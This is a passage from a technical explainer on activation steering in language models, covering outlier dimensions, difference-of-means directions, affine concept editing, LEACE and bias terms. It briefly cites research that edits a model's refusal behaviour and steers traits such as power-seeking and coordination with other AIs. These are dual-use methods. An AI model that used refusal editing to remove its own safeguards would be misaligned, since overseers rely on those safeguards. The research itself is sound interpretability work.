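The evidence for dropping dimensions comes mainly from comparisons of hidden states. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* uses cosine similarity to match sentences with their translations in XLM-R, a model trained on about 100 languages. At layer 8, random sentence pairs have an average cosine of 0.92, of which coordinate 588 contributes 0.77. Without this coordinate, the correct translation stands out much more clearly from the other candidates.

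The benefit doesn't necessarily extend to concept directions. Coordinate 588 has a mean of about −15, but that mean cancels in a difference of means, so dropping the coordinate improves a direction only if the coordinate's variance is also high. The coordinates to drop for cosine comparisons may therefore not be the right ones to drop when estimating directions. The choice also depends on the layer, since the paper finds different outlier dimensions at layer 8 and in the output layer.

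Clipping limits extreme values and leaves the rest unchanged. Activations must be centered first, because clipping a coordinate with a mean of 180 at a limit of 10 would otherwise set it to 10 at every token. A limit of three standard deviations has no effect in the example, because every outlier value is exactly one standard deviation from the mean. A limit of ±1 for all coordinates gives (0, 0.5, 2, 0), the same as standardization. Clipping at several standard deviations is useful for a coordinate that is usually moderate and occasionally very large, but not for one that always fluctuates widely.

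### Batch normalization and learned gains

Batch normalization, without its optional learned parameters, is standardization computed over a batch of examples. *DINOv3* (2025) recommends it for hidden states from a 7-billion-parameter vision model. A few of that model's coordinates have exceptionally large values consistently across images and image patches, the vision model's equivalent of tokens. These values grow with depth and during training.

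The same model also developed very long hidden states at a few patches, mostly in plain backgrounds. Adding four tokens, called registers, eliminated these long hidden states, but the large coordinates remained.

The vision model's final LayerNorm learned to scale the large coordinates down. *DINOv3* therefore recommends applying it to the last layer's output, but warns against using it on earlier layers, where it made results worse on some tasks. Batch normalization and PCA worked on those layers. These results are for classifiers and other systems trained on the hidden states, not for steering. Because the large values are consistent, much of the benefit could come from subtracting the mean, which is unnecessary when computing a difference of means.

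In a language model, we can similarly weight a direction δ by the gains g of the next normalization step. The model multiplies each normalized coordinate by its gain, so the next computation receives a difference roughly proportional to g ⊙ δ. If the outlier dimension has a gain of 0.2 and the others have gains of 1, the weighted direction is (0, 0.5, 2, 0).

The model multiplies each normalized coordinate by its gain, whereas a standard deviation only describes how much the coordinate varies. This is a reason to weight by gains when comparing directions as the next layer receives them. A steering vector that we add before the normalization should stay unweighted, because the model would otherwise apply the gains a second time.

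Gains have two weaknesses as a measure of importance. They apply to only one normalization step, while a coordinate in the residual stream can affect every later layer. Their size is also hard to interpret without the weight matrix that follows. If we divide a gain by ten and multiply the matching column of the matrix by ten, the model computes the same output, but the coordinate would seem unimportant if we judged by the gain alone.

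### Examples with unusually long differences

A few examples can distort the estimate, just as a few dimensions can. If 25 of 500 paired differences are ten times as long as the rest, they make up about a third of the total length and can pull the average towards whatever they have in common.

Unit-length averaging scales each paired difference vᵢ to length 1 before taking the mean:

u = (1/n) Σ vᵢ/|vᵢ|.

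Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, tested unit-length averaging on 20 concepts, such as "hedging" and "humorous". They computed 500 differences per concept, from 5 pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions. They searched for the best layer and steering strength, using a language model to score how strongly the output expressed the concept and how coherent it was. In Gemma 3 27B, unit-length averaging improved the result for 12 of the 20 concepts. The largest gain was 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, and no concept lost more than 1 point.

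The number of improvements is weak evidence, since 12 or more improvements out of 20 would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The sizes of the improvements are more convincing. The largest was for a concept that makes the model keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, where a small set of differences was about ten times as long as the others.

Across concepts in Gemma 3 27B, the gain was higher when the lengths varied more relative to their average (correlation 0.65). This relationship did not hold in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths varied less. Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend unit-length averaging by default only for Gemma 3 27B. Checking the lengths in any model before deciding takes little compute.

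Unit-length averaging can also reduce errors from an outlier dimension, but only if that dimension makes some differences longer than others. Suppose three pairs have the difference (0, 0, 2, 0) and the fourth has (0, 10, 2, 0). Their plain average is again (0, 2.5, 2, 0). Scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging gives about (0, 0.25, 0.80, 0), which raises the cosine with the concept direction from 0.625 to 0.96. But if all four pairs differ by 10 in the outlier dimension, three upwards and one downwards, every difference has the same length, so scaling doesn't change the direction of the average.

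A long difference may be an error, but it may also come from a pair in which the model expresses the concept especially strongly. Scaling every difference to unit length before averaging gives that pair no more weight than a weak one, so it is worth reading the texts behind the longest differences before rescaling.

### Outlier dimensions that predict the answer

Outlier dimensions can contain substantial information about the concept, which weakens the case for shrinking or dropping them. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) show this in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They then tried to solve each task using only the coordinate with the highest variance, with a threshold chosen on 500 training sentences.

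| Model | Average score, full model | Average score, one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 |

In GPT-2, one coordinate out of 768 does nearly as well as the whole model. In BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa it does much worse, but other outlier dimensions can work well instead. On one task, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance in BERT came within 0.6% of the full model's score. Averages hide large differences between tasks. In Pythia-410M, the single coordinate matched the full model on one task and scored below 50% on another.

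Rudman and colleagues repeated the test for every coordinate and found that coordinates with higher variance usually predicted the answer better. Part of this relationship may come from the method, because the thresholds were 0.5 apart, which is coarse for a coordinate whose values barely vary. Fine-tuning also teaches the model to separate the two classes, and a larger separation adds variance. This added variance can't be the whole explanation, because the three coordinates with the highest variance in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning.

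These results are a reason to keep outlier dimensions, but not a reason to avoid standardizing them for a readout. Dividing a coordinate by a constant scales the threshold by the same factor and leaves the accuracy unchanged. A standardized readout also keeps a large weight on an outlier dimension if the classes differ strongly there relative to its spread. It is less certain how far the results apply to concept directions, since researchers usually estimate those in models that haven't been fine-tuned to separate the two classes.

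### Steering only the largest dimensions

Roh and colleagues go further and argue that the largest dimensions are the best ones to steer. They rank dimensions by average magnitude on questions from one subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Their steering vector is the mean hidden state for questions the model answers correctly minus the mean for questions it gets wrong. They keep the vector's values in the 100 to 500 highest-ranked dimensions, out of 2,304, and set the rest to zero.

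In Gemma-2-2B, the restricted vector raised average accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 1.51 for the whole vector. It did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18. Four other models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, also gained more from the restricted vector.

However, the comparison favors the restricted vector. For each subject, the reported accuracy is that of the best setting, measured on the same 50 questions used to choose it. The whole vector was tried at 10 strengths, while the restricted vector was tried at the same strengths with five different numbers of coordinates, for a total of 50 settings. One lucky answer raises accuracy by 2 points, which is more than the average difference between the methods.

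When the number of coordinates is the same for all subjects, each method has 10 settings per subject and most of the advantage disappears:

| Coordinates steered | Average gain | Subjects better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| 200 | 1.61 | 23 / 17 / 17 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 19 / 12 / 26 |
| 400 | 1.86 | 18 / 14 / 25 |
| 500 | 2.07 | 21 / 11 / 25 |
| all 2,304 | 1.51 | – |

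The remaining advantage of up to 0.56 points could be real or due to chance. There is stronger evidence that 100 coordinates, about 4% of the vector, work as well as all of them. Dropping the largest coordinates from a steering vector may therefore remove much of its effect. Confirming this would require steering with the other 96% and with 100 random coordinates, and the MMLU comparisons include neither test.

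Roh and colleagues also set single coordinates to zero at every layer. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points in Gemma-2-2B and 51 points in Qwen3-8B. This shows that the models depend on these coordinates, but not that the coordinates contain knowledge about the subject. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required format.

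Setting a coordinate to zero also removes its constant part. When Sun and colleagues zeroed massive activations in LLaMA2 models, that loss alone broke the models, and the same could be true here. Coordinate 535 in Gemma-2-2B, one of the highest-ranked, reaches 932 at the start-of-text token but no more than about 15 at any other token in the published biology examples.

A second comparison is better evidence that some of the coordinates are specific to a subject. Zeroing the coordinate ranked tenth for the subject itself lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, while zeroing the coordinate ranked tenth for another subject, chosen at random, lowered it by 1.8 points.

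### Testing whether an outlier dimension matters

Other experiments suggest that some outlier dimensions hardly matter after training. Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing the dominant coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. *DINOv3* reports that removing the large coordinates from the trained vision model made no significant difference, but that suppressing them during training made the model worse. These coordinates seem to help the vision model learn without containing much information about individual images.

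The timing also matters in BERT. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* describes an earlier study in which zeroing outlier weights after fine-tuning significantly reduced performance, but the model recovered most of the loss when the weights were zeroed before fine-tuning. A model can thus depend on a dimension for a task that other dimensions could have supported.

These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, layers and kinds of removal. To find out which case applies to a particular dimension and concept, we can replace the dimension with its mean and then use the same three tests as for a removed principal component:

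| Test | The dimension matters | The dimension doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with its mean while the model runs | The output changes | The output stays the same, even if zeroing does damage |
| Estimate the direction from two separate halves of the examples | Its component is similar in both | Its component changes in size or sign |
| Classify new, matched examples with and without it | Accuracy is lower without it | Accuracy stays the same or rises |
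| Steer with its component and with the rest of the vector separately | Its component changes the concept | Only the rest of the vector does |

Each test needs a control. When removing coordinates, one control is to remove the same number of random ones in the same way. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) uses this control and finds that disabling outlier dimensions harms the model significantly while disabling random ones doesn't, although it defines outliers by how much fine-tuning changes the parameters, not by the size of activations. Because random coordinates are usually small, a stricter control is to remove coordinates from an unrelated task that are as large as the ones being tested. For steering, researchers should choose the strength and the number of coordinates on one set of prompts and test them on another.

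The first test checks whether a dimension matters to the model as a whole, and the other three check whether it matters to the concept. The answers can easily differ. If replacing a dimension with its mean ruins the output but its component in δ is pure sampling error, the right choice is to leave the dimension unchanged in the running model and remove it from the direction.

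## Reading and editing a concept with an explicit bias term

A correctly estimated concept direction still lacks a zero point. Taking a difference of means cancels the activations' shared offset, but every hidden state we later read or edit still contains that offset.

The linear score δ · x is 0 at the origin, so using it directly means assuming that the concept is absent at the zero vector. An affine score subtracts a reference point x₀ first:

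δ · (x − x₀) = δ · x − δ · x₀.

The last term is the same number for every text. It acts as the intercept in a classifier, and an edit needs a similar constant, called the bias term.

The eight-vector example doesn't have this problem, because its offset is perpendicular to the concept. In a real model, a small overlap between the offset and the concept is enough to cause it. If the offset is 35 times as long as the class gap |δ| and has a cosine of 0.1 with δ, the midpoint between the classes lies 3.5 gaps from zero. For example, if δ runs from informal to formal text, and informal text averages 6 along this axis and formal text 8, the gap is 2 and the midpoint is 7.

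### The threshold of a difference-of-means probe

A natural rule assigns each text to the class with the nearer mean. A text counts as formal if

|x − μ₊|² < |x − μ₋|².

When we expand both sides, |x|² cancels and the rule becomes

δ · x > (|μ₊|² − |μ₋|²)/2 = δ · (μ₊ + μ₋)/2.

The right-hand side is the score of the midpoint, which is 7 on the formality axis. If we use 0 as the threshold instead, nearly every text counts as formal, and accuracy on a balanced set is about 50% however well the direction separates the classes. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random formal text scores higher than a random informal one, doesn't depend on the threshold, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the threshold is right.

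The midpoint gives the fewest errors if both classes are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s. If only a share p of the texts is formal, the best threshold is

7 + (s²/2) ln((1 − p)/p),

where the 2 is the class gap. With s = 0.5 and one formal text in ten, it rises to about 7.27.

Training a probe without an intercept can also distort its direction. Suppose every hidden state has the value 10 in a coordinate perpendicular to formality, so the class means are (10, 6) and (10, 8). With an intercept of −7, the ideal weights are (0, 1). Without an intercept, the boundary must pass through the origin, and it passes through the midpoint between the classes only if the weights are proportional to (−0.7, 1). The weight on the offset coordinate replaces the intercept, but it tilts the direction 35 degrees from the formality axis. Steering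 with this direction would remove 0.7 units of the offset for every unit of formality added.

### Deriving affine concept editing

To remove a concept, researchers often project its direction out of the hidden state:

x′ = x − proj(x), where proj(x) = (δ · x / |δ|²) δ.

This sends both formal and informal text to 0 on the formality axis, which is three class gaps below the average informal text. The model may never have operated in that range.

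Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, derive an edit with an explicit reference point. They write a hidden state as x₀ plus a displacement and split the displacement into a part perpendicular to δ and a part parallel to it. The parallel part is a(x)δ, where

a(x) = δ · (x − x₀) / |δ|²

is the level of the concept relative to x₀. Replacing this level with a chosen value α gives

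x′ = x − proj(x) + proj(x₀) + αδ.

Two requirements determine the reference and the length of the added vector. The average edited hidden state should match μ₋ when α is 0 and μ₊ when α is 1. Since x − proj(x) has no component along δ, the first requirement means that proj(x₀) must equal proj(μ₋). The added vector must then cover the remaining distance from μ₋ to μ₊, which is exactly δ. The result is affine concept editing:

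x′ = x − proj(x) + proj(μ₋) + αδ.

Plain addition keeps only the terms x and αδ, and plain projection keeps only x − proj(x). The table shows what each edit does to average informal and formal text.

| Edit | Result | Informal, 6 | Formal, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition | x + δ | 8 | 10 |
| projection | x − proj(x) | 0 | 0 |
| projection, then addition | x − proj(x) + δ | 2 | 2 |
| affine edit, α = 0 | x − proj(x) + proj(μ₋) | 6 | 6 |
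| affine edit, α = 1 | x − proj(x) + proj(μ₋) + δ | 8 | 8 |

Adding δ after a plain projection doesn't repair it, because the result is still two gaps below informal text.

With μ₋ as the reference, we can also write the affine edit as x′ = x + (α − a(x))δ, which adds δ with a strength that depends on how much of the concept the text already has. With α = 1, an average formal text does not move, and a formal text at 9 moves down to 8. Repeating the edit has no further effect, whereas adding δ a second time moves the text by another gap.

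### Results and limits

Marshall and colleagues tested the method on one behaviour, refusing requests, in ten open-weight models. A fixed α produced more uniform behaviour across different kinds of prompts than plain addition at a fixed strength. In a recurrent model from the RWKV family, plain projection led to incoherent output, while the affine edit left the text coherent. The researchers inspected that model's hidden states and found that projection alone was too strong an intervention. This fits the explanation that zero was far from the normal range, but one model isn't enough to tell whether the recurrent architecture was responsible.

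The control was not perfect, since the prompt still influenced the behaviour at a given α. The results also depend on choosing a suitable layer and on another language model's judgments of the responses. Plain addition is the better choice when we don't want uniform control, for example when we only want to make a model somewhat more formal while keeping the differences between texts.

### The bias that changes the data least

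Affine concept editing uses a class mean as its reference, but another choice changes the hidden states less. Let A be any fixed matrix and c a bias that we can choose. We want to minimise the average squared change,

E|Ax + c − x|².

Write x as μ + u, where μ is the overall mean and u averages to zero. The change is then

Ax + c − x = (Au − u) + (Aμ + c − μ).

The second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when we square and average:

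E|Ax + c − x|² = E|Au − u|² + |Aμ + c − μ|².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when

c = μ − Aμ.

With this bias, the edit becomes x′ = μ + A(x − μ), which leaves the mean hidden state unchanged. For a projection, the bias c is proj(μ).

In a balanced set of average formal and informal texts, the overall mean is 7. Moving both classes to 7 changes their hidden states by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for moving both to 6 and 50 for moving both to 0. This also explains why setting massive activations to their mean was harmless even where zeroing them broke the model. But the formula minimises only the change to hidden states, and later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others.

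The bias matters even more in edits that reverse a concept. Subtracting twice the projection reflects a hidden state through zero, so informal text goes from 6 to −6 and formal text from 8 to −8. Adding the bias μ − Aμ moves the point of reflection to 7, so informal text goes from 6 to 8 and formal text from 8 to 6.

### LEACE and equal class means

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves this result for the bias as part of a method for erasing a concept. The method, least-squares concept erasure, finds the affine edit that removes all covariance between hidden states and class labels while changing the hidden states as little as possible in mean square. Adding a constant doesn't change covariance, so projecting to zero and projecting to the mean remove the same linear information, and the bias only determines where the edited hidden states end up.

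The method centers and whitens the hidden states, projects out the direction associated with the labels, and reverses the whitening. For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

LEACE therefore reads the concept with Σ⁻¹δ but moves the hidden state along δ. Standardization gave the same two directions for reading and steering, except that Σ also accounts for correlations. In the earlier example, the reading direction is (0, 0.1, 2, 0) and the steering direction is (0, 2.5, 2, 0).

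This makes a large difference to a text that is average except for a value of 5 in the outlier dimension. A centered orthogonal projection subtracts (0, 3.05, 2.44, 0) from it, although its concept value was already neutral. LEACE subtracts only (0, 0.29, 0.24, 0). *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that LEACE reduces to plain projection when the data have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations.

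After LEACE, both classes have the same mean. Belrose and colleagues prove that the class means are equal exactly when, under any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, no linear classifier can do better than predicting the same thing for every text. Equal means imply this because a convex loss averaged over a class is at least as large as the loss for the class's average prediction. For a linear classifier, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If the means are equal, both classes have the same average prediction, and using it for every text does at least as well as the classifier.

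The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which could still use a difference in spread. It also doesn't cover every way of using a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can still rank the classes above chance when their means are equal. Suppose every formal text scores 0, while three quarters of informal texts score −1 and the rest score 3. Both means are 0, but a random formal text outranks a random informal one 75% of the time. A threshold of −0.5 would classify 87.5% of a balanced set correctly.

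In experiments on short biographies, applying LEACE to BERT's hidden states reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to chance, while the accuracy of predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information before every block of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. SAL has no bias term, but it also ignores correlations between features, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the bias contributed.

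Marshall and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that using LEACE in affine concept editing did not make control more uniform and often made it worse. One possible reason is that LEACE makes the class averages equal without setting every text to the same level along δ. In the outlier example, the centered score δ · (x − μ) falls only from 12.5 to 11.3 after LEACE, whereas orthogonal projection reduces it to 0. If later layers respond to the component along δ, most of the variation between texts still reaches them. Another possible reason is error in estimating the covariance, a step for which Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples.

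### When plain addition needs no bias

Adding δ to a hidden state has the same effect wherever the origin is, because δ is a difference. Shifting every hidden state by the same amount shifts the edited ones by that amount too. Plain addition therefore needs no reference point if the aim is to increase a concept by a fixed amount.

It can also be the optimal edit. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, consider editing only the texts without the property, so that their mean matches that of the texts with it. The constraint is Aμ₋ + c = μ₊, and the average squared change is

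E|Au − u|² + |μ₊ − μ₋|²,

where u is now the deviation from μ₋. The second term is fixed, and the first is zero when A leaves everything unchanged. The best edit therefore adds c = δ. Informal texts move from an average of 6 to 8 and keep their differences, while formal texts stay at 8. But this requires knowing which texts are informal, so in practice we need a classifier, and its threshold brings the reference back.

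The edit needs a bias again if it also changes the spread. Singh and colleagues derive a second version that matches the covariance of the target class, with the bias μ₊ − Aμ₋. If formal texts vary twice as much along the axis as informal ones, an informal text at 5 moves to 8 + 2 × (5 − 6) = 6. Without the bias, it would move to 2 × 5 = 10.

Singh and colleagues also explain why erasing a concept isn't the same as steering. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. Steering also requires a target level for the concept, which αδ provides in affine concept editing.

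### Tests on other concepts

Wehner and colleagues list earlier uses of affine edits, such as changing the facts that a model associates with an entity. More recent studies compare setting a concept's level with adding to that level.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses the same kind of edit as affine concept editing but puts zero at the midpoint between the two class means, so the means are at −1 and +1. In tests mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, with traits such as wealth-seeking and a preference for short-term rewards, the edit worked about as well as plain addition when applied to one trait at a time.

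Ogasawara and colleagues saw the advantage when they steered two correlated traits together. The directions for power-seeking and coordination with other AIs have a cosine of 0.87, so adding one vector also moves the model along the other. Setting the levels in sequence has a similar problem, because the second edit partly undoes the first. They therefore solve for both levels at once. Across the pairs of strongly correlated traits, the first trait's score then varied about 45% less with the second trait's setting than under plain addition, and its range roughly doubled.

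They also steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against social bias (BBQ) and toxicity (Toxigen) and towards truthfulness (TruthfulQA). The table shows how often the model preferred the desired answer, in percent.

| Method | BBQ | Toxigen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| addition, with a tuned range | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| setting each level | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
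| setting all levels at once | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Setting the levels raised all three scores, while plain addition lowered them, though BBQ fell by only half a point. Solving for all levels at once was no better here than setting each in turn. Ogasawara and colleagues scored these tests by comparing the model's preference for two given answers, a narrower test than judging free text.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) does test free text, with directions for honesty and compassion. It uses the intercept to decide whether to edit a token. A logistic-regression probe with weights w and intercept c has its boundary at −c/|w| along the unit-length direction. One method moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target, and another mirrors each one across the boundary. On the formality axis,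 with the boundary at 7 and a target of 8, the first method moves a token at 6.9 to 8, while the second moves it only to 7.1. Both leave tokens above 7 unchanged.

In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, both methods and plain addition largely restored honesty and compassion when the system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. The three differed mainly in their side effects. In the Llama model, plain addition lowered scores on all three general benchmarks and caused more repetition in long conversations, while mirroring preserved general ability best. Part of the benefit must come from leaving many tokens unchanged, so these results don't isolate the effect of the bias term.

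The evidence from *MidSteer* is mixed. Gaintseva and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity towards helpfulness. At the highest strength, mirroring through zero reduced the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11, while the score with LEACE's centered version was 8.47. At a lower strength, both scored about 8.5. In an image model, mirroring through zero turned horses into motorcycles as successfully as the centered version did. Gaintseva and colleagues edited the outputs of attention layers instead of the residual stream, and the offset along these directions may have been small there. The centered version also uses the covariance, so the bias alone doesn't explain even the large difference.

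Both versions also share a disadvantage: because a reflection swaps the two concepts, they turned motorcycles into horses as well as horses into motorcycles. *MidSteer* avoids this by changing the source concept's covariance with the hidden states to match the target's, without requiring the reverse. It kept the bias μ − Aμ and left motorcycles almost unchanged.

A bias term can't fix a poor direction. If the positive and negative examples overlap heavily along δ, no reference point will separate them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of plain addition varied greatly between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Plain addition worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated.

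### Choosing the reference and keeping it current

The best reference depends on the purpose. The midpoint of the class means suits two-way classification, and a class mean suits an edit that should produce a known level. The overall mean suits erasure because using it changes the hidden states least, but it depends on the mix of texts. If 90% of them are informal, the overall mean on the formality axis is 6.2, compared with 7 for an even mix. A neutral set is useful when neither class represents normal text, which may not lie halfway between the two.

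For a single direction δ, only the reference's component along δ matters, so the reference set has to be accurate in just one dimension, rather than in all d as it does for estimating a direction. If texts have a standard deviation of 1 along the formality axis, the average of 100 of them is typically within 0.1 of the true value, which is a twentieth of the class gap.

The bigger risk is that the reference value no longer fits the texts. Suppose a new chat template raises every score by 1.5, so informal text averages 7.5 and formal text 9.5. The old threshold of 7 now labels almost everything formal. An affine edit that sets scores to the old informal mean of 6 puts texts 1.5 below the new informal mean, which is three quarters of the gap between informal and formal text. The AUROC and the amount that adding δ changes the scores stay the same, because neither depends on the reference value.

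Herbster and colleagues ran into this problem with the concept of honesty. In Llama, the hidden states of ordinary benchmark prompts lay around or below the boundary fitted to honest and dishonest answers. Moving those tokens to a fixed target reduced the model's general ability. Mirroring did less harm, since it barely moves tokens near the boundary. For honesty in Qwen and compassion in both models, moving tokens to a target preserved general ability.

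But a reference can still work after the model changes. Herbster and colleagues applied the direction and boundary from the original Llama model to a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuned model's score on the honesty benchmark MASK rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the fixed target and to 74.6% with mirroring.

An edit also changes the hidden states that reach later layers, so references already computed for those layers can become outdated within the same run. To avoid this when erasing a concept at every layer, Belrose and colleagues fit and apply the edit at the first layer before computing the mean and covariance for the next one.

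Unlabeled text isn't always enough to update a reference. If the average formality score rises from 7 to 7.8, the new template may have shifted every text's score by 0.8, or the share of formal texts may have risen from 50% to 90%. Only the first case requires a new reference. A few labeled examples from each class in the new setting can distinguish the two cases, because only a shift in the offset moves both class means.
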